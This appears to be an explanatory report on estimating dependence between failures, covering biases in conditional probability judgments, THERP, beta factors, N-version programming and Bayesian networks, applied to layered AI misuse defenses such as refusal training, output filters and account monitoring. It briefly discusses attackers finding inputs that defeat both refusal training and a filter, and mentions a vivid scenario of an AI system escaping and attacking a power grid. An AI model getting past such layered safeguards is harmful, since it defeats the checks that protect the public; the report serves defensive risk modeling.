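Researchers disagree about whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that a cause will produce its effect. In 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother does, or a mother is more likely to have blue eyes if her daughter does. The two probabilities are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Of the participants, 75 said they were equal, 69 said the first was higher and 21 said the second was. Werner and colleagues caution that the wording of the question may explain some of this preference for reasoning from cause to effect. AI experts with a similar preference would overestimate the chance that a theft leads to an attack.

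In *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, Fernbach and Darlow (2009) found the opposite error. They asked 180 people about 40 cases, such as a mother's drug addiction causing addiction in her newborn. Some participants estimated the chance of the effect given the cause. Others estimated how likely the cause was to produce the effect by itself (w) and how likely the effect was without that cause (a). If the causes work independently, the chance of the effect given the cause should be w + a − wa. This formula gave an average of 0.81, but people's direct answers averaged 0.72. Participants seemed to be judging w alone. Their estimates of the chance of the cause given the effect showed no bias.

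Suppose, using invented numbers, that theft of a model has a 0.3 chance of producing an attack and other causes have a 0.2 chance. The probability of an attack given a theft is then 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44. An expert who forgets the other causes would say 0.3, which is about a third too low. If theft had only a 0.1 chance of producing an attack, the correct answer would be 0.28. The expert would say 0.1, which is below the 0.2 chance from other causes alone and so implies that a theft makes an attack *less* likely. The error almost disappears when other causes are rare, so it probably matters more for everyday filter failures than for an unprecedented attack.

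Fernbach and Darlow compared people's judgments with other people's judgments, so they measured consistency, not accuracy. Still, their 40 cases are better evidence than one question about eye color. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports the same pattern among medical professionals, who neglected other causes when reasoning from cause to effect but not from effect to cause.

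### Joint events, shared sources and explained failures

In the conjunction fallacy, people rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Lagnado and Sloman (2006) asked whether a randomly chosen man is more likely to have had more than one heart attack, or to have had more than one and be over 55. Most participants chose the second, perhaps because age seems to explain the heart attacks. Similarly, "someone steals an AI model and uses it to shut down a hospital network" can sound more probable than "someone shuts down a hospital network", although the first is a case of the second. The result shows that the mistake is common, but not how much it would inflate a stated probability.

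Some people interpret "and" as "and then", so they give a conditional probability when asked for a joint one. If a defense fails one time in ten and its backup fails in half of those cases, they would put the probability that both fail at 0.5 instead of 0.05.

An expert who overlooks a shared source can estimate too high or too low. If one team tested two filters with attacks that were too easy, both measured failure rates are too low, and an expert who treats them as separate findings will underestimate the chance that both filters fail. Repeated warnings can lead to an overestimate. Suppose an expert gives a 0.1 probability that one group is planning both a cyberattack and a biological attack, then reads three reports of such a plan, each three times as likely to appear if the plan is real than if it is not. The probability should rise to 0.75 if the reports are independent, but only to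 0.25 if all three repeat the same informant. These numbers are invented to illustrate how large the error could be, and they don't show how often experts make it.

Explaining away is the drop in the probability of one cause when a different cause is found to account for the same effect. Suppose a model's refusal training fails, and the only possible causes are a flaw it shares with the filter and a new trick that defeats the training but not the filter. Each is present with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and either is enough to cause the failure. The failure raises the probability of the shared flaw from 0.1 to 0.53. If investigators then find that the attacker used the new trick, the probability of the shared flaw should fall back to 0.1. An expert who lowers it only to 0.3 will expect the filter to fail three times as often as they should, assuming that only the shared flaw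 can break the filter.

Fernbach and Darlow's results give some reason to think people can make this kind of adjustment. When other causes were strong, participants put the probability of the cause given the effect at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.82 when other causes were weak. The calculated values were 0.61 and 0.79. But the researchers never told participants that another cause had occurred, so this isn't a direct test of explaining away.

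### Two pressures on AI experts

Vivid stories of linked catastrophe probably raise estimates of dependence. Typically, a system escapes, attacks the power grid and releases a pathogen, and each step seems to follow from the last. Werner and colleagues describe research suggesting that people find a conditional event more likely when they can easily imagine how it would happen. Recent cases have a similar effect. *Errors/Biases in Clinical Decision Making* (2015) gives the example of a clinician whose last five patients with panic disorder also had symptoms of an eating disorder. The clinician would probably overestimate how often the two occur together.

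Fear may add to this. In 1989 Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed women pictures of snakes or spiders, mushrooms and flowers, followed by an electric shock, a tone or nothing. The pictures had no relation to what followed. Women who strongly feared the animals overestimated how often shocks followed the animal pictures, more than women with little fear did. The same may not hold for people who worry about AI, since a snake phobia is quite different from a considered view of a risk.

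Specialization probably lowers estimates of dependence, though this too is an inference. A biologist may know many ways for a biological attack to succeed but few ways for a cyberattack to make one easier, and a security engineer has the opposite gap. If each is asked only about a familiar field, nobody has to think about the connections, and the analyst may mistake the lack of reported connections for independence.

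The two pressures may not cancel out, because they could affect different estimates. Many stories connect one spectacular threat to another, but a supplier shared by two filters makes a dull story. Experts might therefore overestimate the dependence between threats and underestimate the dependence between defense failures.

Inflating the probability of a double failure as a form of caution would count the same caution twice. Watts and colleagues cite an evolutionary argument for such upward errors, that mistaking a branch for a snake does less harm than the reverse. A planner may likewise prefer an unnecessary backup to a double failure, but that preference is already a reason to add the backup, even when the probability of a double failure is low.

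### What reduces the errors

Werner and colleagues recommend **frequency wording** to reduce confusion about conditional probabilities. An expert who is asked "In how many of the 200 years with a leak does an attack follow?" can see which group to start from. The wording suits repeated events better than a single future year, for which the 200 years are imaginary. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Participants in the air-pollution experiment gave their conditional probabilities as counts and still made large errors.

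The joint-probability tables that improved coherence in Moskowitz and Sarin's experiment may also help prevent the confused conditional. In the leak example, a table shows the 6 percent and the 60 percent side by side, so an expert is less likely to mistake one for the other. Tables help less with illusory correlation, because an expert can fill one with coherent numbers for a link that doesn't exist.

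Some kinds of **training** have better evidence than others. Watts and colleagues report that simply teaching people about a bias and telling them to avoid it has mostly failed, though their evidence comes from biases other than illusory correlation, such as the tendency to see past events as predictable. For illusory correlation, they cite a 2011 study by Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo, in which people made the error less when they understood the conditions that produce it. Training with feedback looks more promising, given how well weather forecasters do. AI experts can't get feedback on catastrophes, but they could practice by predicting how often two filters miss the same test attacks. It is unknown whether that skill would carry over to judging hostile groups.

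**Listing causes before giving numbers** addresses the neglect that Fernbach and Darlow found. In an experiment by Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016), most participants who could look up information for a diagnostic problem did not seek evidence about the alternative hypothesis on their own, but a facilitator can ask for it. Werner and colleagues suggest that experts describe the relationship in words first and consider several scenarios. They also suggest that the panel include people from different backgrounds, which should also help with overspecialization. Listing only ways for two defenses to fail together could make a joint failure easier to imagine and push the estimate too high, so experts should also list ways for one to fail while the other holds.

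### Refining a judgment in steps

*Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (Werner, Bedford and Quigley, 2018) presents a method for getting more detail from an expert while keeping the answers consistent. It works for quantities with many possible values, such as the number of attacks in a year. The analyst first asks for the probability that one quantity is above its median if the other is above its own, then asks the same about smaller and smaller ranges, with only one condition in each question. After every answer, the analyst calculates the lowest and highest values that the next answer can take without contradicting the earlier ones, and explains these limits to the expert.

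Suppose an expert says that when bank losses from cyberattacks are above their median, hospital losses have a 0.7 probability of being above theirs. The analyst then asks for the same probability when bank losses are in their top 40 percent. The first answer means that both losses are above their medians in 35 percent of years. Moving from the top half of bank losses to the top 40 percent excludes 10 percent of years, so bank losses are in their top 40 percent and hospital losses are above their median in 25 to 35 percent of years. To be consistent with the first answer, the second must therefore be between 0.625 (0.25/0.4) and 0.875 (0.35/0.4).

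The method chooses the copula closest to independence that fits all the experts' answers, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a particular shape of dependence. But the method may underestimate the probability of joint extremes that the questions didn't cover.

Werner, Bedford and Quigley tried the method on the numbers of terrorist attacks in Central Asia and Western Europe in 2017. Sixteen experts estimated each region's number separately, and one expert judged the dependence. That expert first used a separate technique called scenario mapping, which meant starting from a very violent year in Central Asia, working back to events that could cause it, and then working forward to what those events would do in Western Europe. Because different groups were active in the two regions, the expert considered them close to independent, with a slight negative link. Some of the answers in the May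 2018 manuscript are hard to reconcile with this view or with each other:

| If there are more than | Probability of more than | Answer | Answer if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 attacks in Central Asia | 62 attacks in Western Europe | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 199 attacks in Central Asia | 197 attacks in Western Europe | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 199 attacks in Central Asia | 225 attacks in Western Europe | 0.04 | 0.01 |
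| 225 attacks in Western Europe | 199 attacks in Central Asia | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The first answer is far from the value that independence would give. The third is impossible given the second, because any year with more than 225 attacks also has more than 197. The last two answers concern the same joint event but imply probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0001, a twentyfold difference. Swapping them removes the contradiction with the second answer and brings the two joint probabilities to 0.0005 and 0.0004. Confusing the two conditional probabilities would produce this pattern, but so would an error in preparing the table. In either case, the method's own limits should have ruled out the 0.04.

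The trial had one expert and no comparison group, so it shows how the method works but not whether it makes judgments more accurate. *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty* (Werner, 2018) also includes a study of antibiotic resistance in which experts judged the dependence between resistance rates in the UK in 2021. That year has passed, so researchers could now compare the experts' estimates with the actual rates, although a single year would be a weak test of dependence.

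## How do safety engineers judge shared failures without failure records?

Redundant equipment seldom fails together, so a single plant has few shared failures to count. Safety engineers often ask experts which of five levels of dependence fits two tasks, or whether two pumps share a room, instead of asking for a conditional probability. A formula or scoring table then converts the answer into a number. Engineers have used these methods for decades, long enough for researchers to check some of the numbers.

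### Five levels of dependence

The best-known scale belongs to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, a method for estimating how often nuclear plant operators make mistakes. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, published it as a draft, and the final version followed in 1983. The analyst takes two tasks, such as closing a valve and later checking that it is closed, and judges how closely they are related in function, place and time. That judgment sets the level of dependence, and each level has a number K. If A is failure at the first task and B is failure at the second, then

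P(B given A) = (1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1)

The formula is a weighted average of 1 (certain failure) and P(B), the probability of failure if the first task has no influence. The weight on certain failure is 1/(K + 1).

| Level | K | Weight on certain failure | P(B given A) if P(B) = 0.05 | P(B given A) if P(B) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| High | 1 | 50% | 0.525 | 0.501 |
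| Moderate | 6 | 14.3% | 0.186 | 0.144 |
| Low | 19 | 5% | 0.098 | 0.051 |
| Zero | infinite | 0% | 0.05 | 0.001 |

For rare failures, the dependence level matters far more than P(B). In the last column, choosing "low" instead of "zero" raises the estimate about fiftyfold, from 0.001 to 0.051. The labels can also mislead. When two failures are equally likely, the weight equals the ordinary correlation between them, so "moderate" dependence is a correlation of only 0.14.

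The formula can give impossible answers if the analyst puts the wrong number into it. Suppose a defense fails with probability 0.1 and its backup, according to field records, fails with probability 0.01. Moderate dependence gives a conditional probability of 0.151, so both would fail with probability 0.015, which is impossible because the backup's total failure probability is only 0.01. The analyst has used the backup's overall failure rate for P(B), and that rate already includes the failures it shares with the first defense. P(B) should exclude those failures, but analysts seldom have records that exclude them.

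Swain and Guttmann chose the weights without a documented basis and recommended that others revise them once data became available. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that analysts have used the original weights for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated the weights from the mistakes of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. The weights for their eight example pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 percent, all above THERP's "moderate" level.

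Those estimates are shaky, partly because each pair rests on 12 to 16 attempts and one or two joint failures. Yang and Park also set P(B) to 0.001, a standard value from another method, because the students' own error rates might already include dependence. But the students failed far more often than that. In one pair, the second action failed in about 33 percent of attempts overall and in 53 percent of those where the first had failed. The weight for that pair is 53 percent if P(B) is 0.001 and about 30 percent if it is 0.33, and the true value could lie between them.

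The scale also has no level between 14 and 50 percent, and Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, note that THERP does not cover the range of dependence consistently. It has no level for negative dependence either, as when a first mistake makes an operator more careful. Under newer NRC guidance, the analyst first decides whether two failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. For cases in between, the analyst can use a quick screening value or work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second task, for example by leaving less time for it. Working this out gives the expert something concrete to think about, but takes longer than picking a level.

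### The beta factor

For equipment, engineers more often use the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its twin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two shutdown valves fails to close with probability 0.01 and that beta is 10 percent. A shared cause then disables both with probability 0.001. Each valve also fails independently with probability 0.009, so both fail this way with probability 0.000081. The total probability that both valves fail is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 it would be if all their failures were independent.

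Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so a third identical valve would reduce it only to about 0.0010. Lowering beta from 10 to 5 percent would nearly halve the risk. Beta works much like the weight in THERP, where "low" dependence corresponds to a beta of about 5 percent.

The basic model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, but it may disable only two out of four. The alpha factor model gives a separate share to each number of components that fail together, which requires more data. Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014), in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, describe this difficulty for Britain's gas-cooled reactors, a small fleet with many unusual parts. For the components they had analyzed, the fleet's own records gave a share of zero for failures of three or more components at once.

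When a type of shared failure is possible but has never been recorded, Rowlands and El-Shanawany estimate its likelihood by combining the record with a prior, an estimate made before seeing the data. In their invented example, a group of four components has 11 single failures, two double failures, one triple and no quadruple. Combining these counts with a prior that treats the four outcomes alike gives quadruple failures a share of 1/18, or about 6 percent. Because no quadruple failure was recorded, that share depends only on the prior and the total number of recorded failures. When they estimated each share separately, the results added up to 1.12 instead of 1.

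### From a checklist to a number

Where even that much data is missing, engineers can estimate beta from a checklist. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) describes the main ones. Humphreys published an early version in 1987, with eight factors weighted by expert judgment, that gave betas from 0.01 to 30 percent. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes/no questions about topics such as physical separation, diversity of technology, maintenance procedures and staff training. Each "yes" adds points, and a table converts the total into a beta between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves, or between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic units that connect them. The Unified Partial Method, the standard approach in the British nuclear industry, scores a system in eight similar categories.

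The points in the BETAPLUS checklist show what its designers thought mattered. One column, in *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* of the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, gives up to 85 points if two channels are on separate circuit boards, 90 if in separate racks and 95 if in separate rooms, so most of the credit comes from the first, cheapest step. Pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical one earns up to 100 points, while pairing a processor with hardwired electronics earns 70.

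The questions separate root causes from coupling factors, which an expert might otherwise mix up. A root cause, such as sand in a pipe, makes a component fail. A coupling factor, such as having two similar valves on that pipe, exposes several components to the same cause. Engineers can remove the root cause by filtering out the sand, or the coupling factor by moving one of the valves. An expert who doesn't know how often the valves fail together can usually still say whether they share a pipe or whether the same technician calibrates both.

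The checklists are crude in some ways. Hauge and colleagues point out that improving the separation of components may not change the IEC result, because reaching the next value of beta usually takes better answers to several questions. Features that seem protective can also have drawbacks. Using two kinds of sensor reduces shared design flaws, but technicians get less practice with each kind and may make more mistakes. The Unified Partial Method adds up its scores, but Zitrou (2006), in *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures*, worked with experts to build an alternative in which one protective feature can change the value of another.

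### How well the checklists match experience

The case for a checklist is that experience with real plants links its scores to actual failures, but the link is fairly weak. Rowlands and El-Shanawany report that the weights in the Unified Partial Method came from an analysis of electrical systems and discussions with engineers, and they call it "largely divorced from real operational experience". The engineers drew on what they had seen in plants, but nobody had fitted the weights to a set of recorded failures.

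Hauge and colleagues used field records to check the oil and gas industry's generic betas, which had come mostly from expert judgment and nuclear industry figures. With staff from six Norwegian installations, they reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications to find dangerous failures that had gone unnoticed until a test or an emergency, then looked for those with a shared cause. They proposed betas of 11 to 20 percent for seven groups of equipment, where the industry's handbook had used 5 to 7 percent. The largest increase, from 5 to 20 percent, was for fire dampers, the flaps that close ventilation ducts in a fire. Of their 44 failures, 23 belonged to common-cause events. All seven proposed betas are above the IEC checklist's 10 percent maximum for such equipment.

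Engineers had therefore been too optimistic by a factor of two to four, even in an industry with trained staff and regular testing. Estimates can also be too pessimistic. Rowlands and El-Shanawany cite a study in which the Unified Partial Method gave much higher probabilities of joint failure than plant data did.

Even with failure records, engineers can get different values of beta. Among the level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, 54 had failed. Thirteen of these failures occurred in three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta of 24 percent. A second formula counts each event as if it had disabled only two transmitters, and gives 13 percent. A third assumes that the transmitters work in groups of nine, and gives 18 percent. Hauge and colleagues also counted simultaneous failures of components that were not backups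 for each other, so the first formula's estimate is probably too high.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Shared failures are a harder problem in software, because a second copy of a program has the same flaws as the first and will fail on the same inputs. The IEC checklist helps little here, since Interoperable Europe's summary of *IEC 61508-6:2010* describes it as a method for hardware-related failures. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) has since adapted the beta factor to software in nuclear control systems.

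In N-version programming, an older idea, several people write the same program separately and put their programs' outputs to a vote. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps, and Swedish railways used two for signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Calculations of the benefit assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

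Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

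Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their failure rates if failures were independent. That gap was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The pairs vary widely around the average. Each pair in the table has one program from the University of Virginia and one from the University of California, Irvine, and the expected numbers come from multiplying the two programs' failure rates.

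| Programs | Failures of each in a million inputs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.2 | 325 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Whenever program 8 failed, program 20 failed too, although their programmers studied in different states. In THERP's terms, that is complete dependence, while programs 6 and 22 were close to independent. An expert who knew only that different people had written the programs could not have told which pair was dependent.

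A second program still helped a great deal. From Knight and Leveson's counts, an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million and an average pair failed together on about 13, so the second program reduced failures by a factor of about 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900. An analyst who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated how much the second program improved safety.

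The shared faults came from similar misunderstandings. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts they found hard.

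The result comes from one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson left open whether the result would hold for other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that writing programs separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence for extremely reliable software, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

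The question has become practical again. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, notes that language models have made code so easy to write that people are experimenting with many versions of a program built from one specification. If a single model writes every version, its habitual mistakes are a coupling factor that the students did not have.

### Which parts would work for AI defenses

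Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* for adapting safety engineering's methods to AI. The questions in a beta checklist seem the easiest part to adapt. For a model's refusal training and a separate filter, an analyst could ask whether both learned from the same examples, whether the filter is built on the same underlying model, whether one team tested both, and whether one faulty update could affect both. Most engineers at the company could answer these questions, even if they didn't know how to estimate the probability that the filter fails if the training fails.

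Components that several safeguards share should be modeled separately. Hauge and colleagues describe shutdown valves that closed too slowly because they shared a hydraulic unit, which probably had air in its lines after an overhaul. They recommend treating such a unit as its own source of failure. If two AI filters run on the same server, an outage of that server should also get its own probability instead of being covered by a higher beta.

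The scores are much harder to carry over to AI. Putting equipment in separate rooms reduces the shared risk from fire and flooding, and engineers have seen plenty of both. Nobody knows how many points two filters should get for having different training data. Even the generic betas for oil and gas equipment, which drew on figures from the nuclear industry, were too low by a factor of two to four. A new AI checklist would have no such figures to draw on, so there is little reason to expect its betas to be more accurate. It could still help a company decide which shared feature to remove first, because that decision doesn't require an exact beta.

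Attackers also differ from random faults because they look for shared weaknesses. Programs 3 and 20 failed together on 325 of a million random inputs. An attacker who found one of those inputs and could resubmit it would defeat both programs every time. The rate of joint failure would affect how long the search took, but not how often the attack worked afterward.

Tests with random or routine attacks will therefore tend to make two AI defenses look more independent than they are against a determined attacker. A company could run a better test by paying people to try to defeat both layers and recording what share of the attacks that get past the first also get past the second. That share is the conditional probability to use in the risk calculation, at least for attackers as skilled as the testers. If a company has no such results, THERP's "low" dependence is a safer starting point than independence,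 though the Norwegian records suggest that even its 5 percent may be too low.

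## How is a Bayesian network filled in from expert judgment?

Engineers using a beta checklist record which features two defenses share, then represent all the resulting risk with one number. A Bayesian network instead gives each important shared cause its own variable. The network is a diagram in which arrows run from parent variables to their children, and each variable has a probability for every combination of its parents' states.

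Suppose an AI company has three defenses against misuse: refusal training, a filter on the model's answers, and a team that monitors accounts. Its experts estimate a 0.2 probability that AI capability will jump next year, which would give attackers much better tools. Each defense fails against a determined attacker with probability 0.6 if the jump happens and 0.05 if it doesn't. All the numbers about this company are invented.

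### Drawing the arrows

Experts build a network in two stages. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) describes the first as a discussion in ordinary language of which variables matter, which states each can take and where the arrows go. In the second stage, the experts supply the probabilities, which is harder for them.

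For the company, the first stage produces four variables and three arrows, one from the jump to each defense. The experts also need to define "jump" precisely enough that everyone could agree afterward on whether it happened. Otherwise they will give probabilities for different events.

Arrows usually run from cause to effect. An arrow from filter failure to a jump in AI capability could represent the same joint probabilities, but it would mislead anyone who used the network to test a plan, because repairing the filter would seem to make the jump less likely.

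Leaving out an arrow is also a judgment. The company's diagram has no arrow between the refusal training and the filter, which means that once someone knows whether the jump happened, learning that the training failed gives them no more information about whether the filter will fail. A facilitator can check this by asking an expert, "If you already knew that the jump had happened, would learning that the training had failed change your probability that the filter fails?" If the expert says yes, the diagram needs another arrow or another common cause.

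### Why a common cause can replace a correlation

The experts' three numbers are enough to calculate how often the defenses fail together.

| Event | Calculation | With the common cause | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given defense fails | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Two given defenses both fail | 0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.05² | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| All three fail | 0.2 × 0.6³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ | 0.043 | 0.004 |

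These numbers imply a correlation of 0.36 between any two failures, although nobody estimated one. After one defense fails, the probability of the jump rises from 0.2 to 0.75, and the probability that a second defense fails rises from 0.16 to 0.46. After two failures, the jump is almost certain, and the third defense fails with probability 0.59.

Even if the experts gave the right correlation for every pair of defenses, the probability that all three fail could be anything from 0 to 0.074. To determine that probability without a common cause in the network, they would have to answer questions such as "If the training has failed and the filter has held, how likely is the monitoring team to fail?" The table implies an answer of 0.36, but few people could arrive at it by intuition.

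With three defenses, the common cause makes the questions easier but doesn't reduce their number. If the defenses have different failure rates, the experts must estimate one probability for the jump and two for each defense. That makes seven, the same number needed to describe the three failures directly. The common cause does reduce the number when there are more defenses. With ten, it requires 21 probabilities, while the direct description requires 1,023.

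Werner and colleagues describe this as adding explanatory variables that are easier to judge than the dependence itself. In their example, the costs of separate activities in a project tend to rise together. An expert may struggle to say how strongly two costs are linked, but can say how a shortage of qualified staff would affect each.

### How the questions multiply

The number of probabilities a child needs is the product of its parents' numbers of states, times one less than its own number of states. A yes/no child with one yes/no parent needs two probabilities. With three such parents it needs eight, and with ten it needs 1,024. Drużdżel says in the lecture slides *Canonical Models* that variables with 10 to 15 parents are not uncommon. Parents with more than two states increase the number further. In an example from *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, three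 parents with five states each lead to 125 questions about a single child, and experts with limited time rarely want to answer that many.

People who build Bayesian networks often have no alternative to asking experts. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) cites a review of 69 networks for environmental risk, in which 18 relied on expert judgment alone and another 41 combined it with data.

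Presenting the questions well helps when experts must estimate a moderately long list of probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* describes giving doctors each question as a short piece of text, for a network about cancer of the oesophagus. The work took about two months, with a two-hour interview every two weeks. The doctors felt comfortable with the method and tended to think in words when they were unsure of a number. But they took "improbable" to mean 5 percent or less, when it was meant to be about 15 percent, so a scale labelled with words can introduce errors.

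Some answers need more care than others. Drużdżel (2024), in *Building Bayesian Networks*, advises builders not to worry too much about precise probabilities and to use sensitivity analysis, which means changing one number at a time to see how much the result moves. If the company's experts put the failure probability after a jump at 0.7 instead of 0.6, the probability that all three defenses fail rises from 0.043 to 0.069. If they instead double the failure probability without a jump, from 0.05 to 0.1, the probability that all three fail rises only to 0.044. Further discussion is therefore better spent on the failure probability after a jump.

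### Noisy-OR

Suppose the experts add theft of the filter's design and a faulty update as two more causes of a filter failure. The filter now has three yes/no parents and needs eight probabilities. The most popular shortcut, noisy-OR, assumes that each cause can break the filter by itself with a certain probability. Its leaky form produces all eight probabilities from four expert answers.

The expert first gives the leak, which is the probability that the filter fails when none of the three causes is present, here 0.05. For each cause, the expert then gives the probability that it would break the filter with every other cause absent, including causes that nobody put in the diagram. Suppose these are 0.58 for the jump, 0.4 for the theft and 0.2 for the update. The filter holds only if it survives the leak and every cause that is present, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities that it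 survives each one. With the jump and the theft, that gives 0.95 × 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the filter fails with probability 0.76. With the jump alone, it fails with probability 0.60, as before.

Without the leak, the filter could never fail unless one of the listed causes was present, which is rarely realistic. With a leak, the question to the expert can be worded in two ways, named after Max Henrion and Francisco Javier Díez. In Henrion's wording, the expert assumes that the other listed causes are absent but unlisted ones may be present, and the answer for the jump is 0.60. In Díez's, the expert assumes that unlisted causes are absent too, and the answer is 0.58. Either works if the analyst knows which question the expert answered. Confusing them hardly matters with a leak of 0.05, but with a leak of 0.3, treating a Henrion answer of 0.6 as a Díez answer would raise the probability of failure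 from 0.6 to 0.72.

Drużdżel lists the conditions for using noisy-OR. Each cause must be able to produce the effect without the others, the causes must work through independent mechanisms, and unlisted causes must be independent of the listed ones. The company's example may break the second condition. Attackers with more capable AI could probably make better use of a stolen design, so the probability of the effect given both the jump and the theft might be much higher than 0.76.

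Noisy-OR also cannot represent something that makes failure less likely, such as an engineer on call who can patch the filter during an attack. Maaskant and Druzdzel's *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences* extends it to such cases with the DeMorgan gate. If the engineer stops half of the failures that would otherwise happen, the gate multiplies the failure probability by 0.5, so the 0.60 after a jump becomes 0.30.

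### Do people answer these questions more accurately?

Adam Zagorecki and Marek Druzdzel tested noisy-OR questions in 2004. Participants studied an imaginary rock that sometimes showed anti-gravity, an effect with three possible causes. They chose which causes to switch on and watched what happened, so the researchers knew what each person had seen. The participants then described the relationship by answering both kinds of noisy-OR question and by giving a full set of conditional probabilities. According to Werner and colleagues, answers to the leaky question, in Díez's wording, came closest to what the participants had observed, and direct conditional probabilities were the least accurate.

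The rock followed noisy-OR, so the shortcut had an advantage that it may not have with real threats. If causes reinforce each other, a person could answer every noisy-OR question perfectly and the resulting table would still be wrong.

A similar experiment found a smaller benefit. Maaskant and Druzdzel had 24 graduate students play a game with four inputs, two that promoted success and two that worked against it. After 160 trials, the students estimated all 16 conditional probabilities directly and also answered the questions for the DeMorgan gate. The average error was 0.24 with the gate and 0.26 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though the game followed the gate's rules. Maaskant and Druzdzel excluded one student who seemed to confuse promoting with inhibiting, a mistake that an analyst in a real session might not notice.

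These shortcuts are therefore useful more for saving time than for improving accuracy. Maaskant and Druzdzel count 21 questions for their gate with ten parents, compared with 1,024 for the full table. An expert who answers both kinds of question about equally well will do better with the short list, if only because nobody stays attentive for a thousand questions.

Zagorecki and Druzdzel later tested how often the assumptions hold in practice by searching three existing networks for tables that noisy-MAX, a version of noisy-OR for variables with more than two states, could reproduce. It fitted up to half of the tables well. They saw this as support for the method, and the result is encouraging because nobody had built the tables with the shortcut in mind, but at least half did not fit well. Li, Poupart and van Beek (2011) call noisy-OR and noisy-MAX perhaps the most widely used patterns in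 practice, and large networks for medical diagnosis depend on them. Attackers deliberately combine weaknesses in AI defenses, so a facilitator should at least ask the expert about one pair of causes occurring together and compare the answer with the calculated one.

### Interpolation and ranked nodes

In interpolation, the expert gives the probability of failure with no causes present and with all of them present, then says how much of the difference each cause accounts for. Suppose the expert estimates 0.05 and 0.81 for the filter, and attributes half of the rise to the jump, a third to the theft and a sixth to the update. For each combination of causes, the analyst adds their shares of the rise to 0.05. Interpolation takes four answers, as leaky noisy-OR does, but gives a different table.

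| Causes present | Failure probability, leaky noisy-OR | Failure probability, interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Update | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Theft | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Jump | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Theft and update | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Jump and update | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Jump and theft | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The two methods agree at the extremes and differ by up to 0.17 in between. Straight-line interpolation assumes that a cause adds the same amount to the probability whatever else is present. Under noisy-OR, a cause adds less when others are present, because the filter may already have failed. An expert who gives one more answer, such as the probability with the jump alone, can show which assumption is closer to their beliefs. Werner and colleagues describe a piecewise version of interpolation, which draws straight lines between several such answers.

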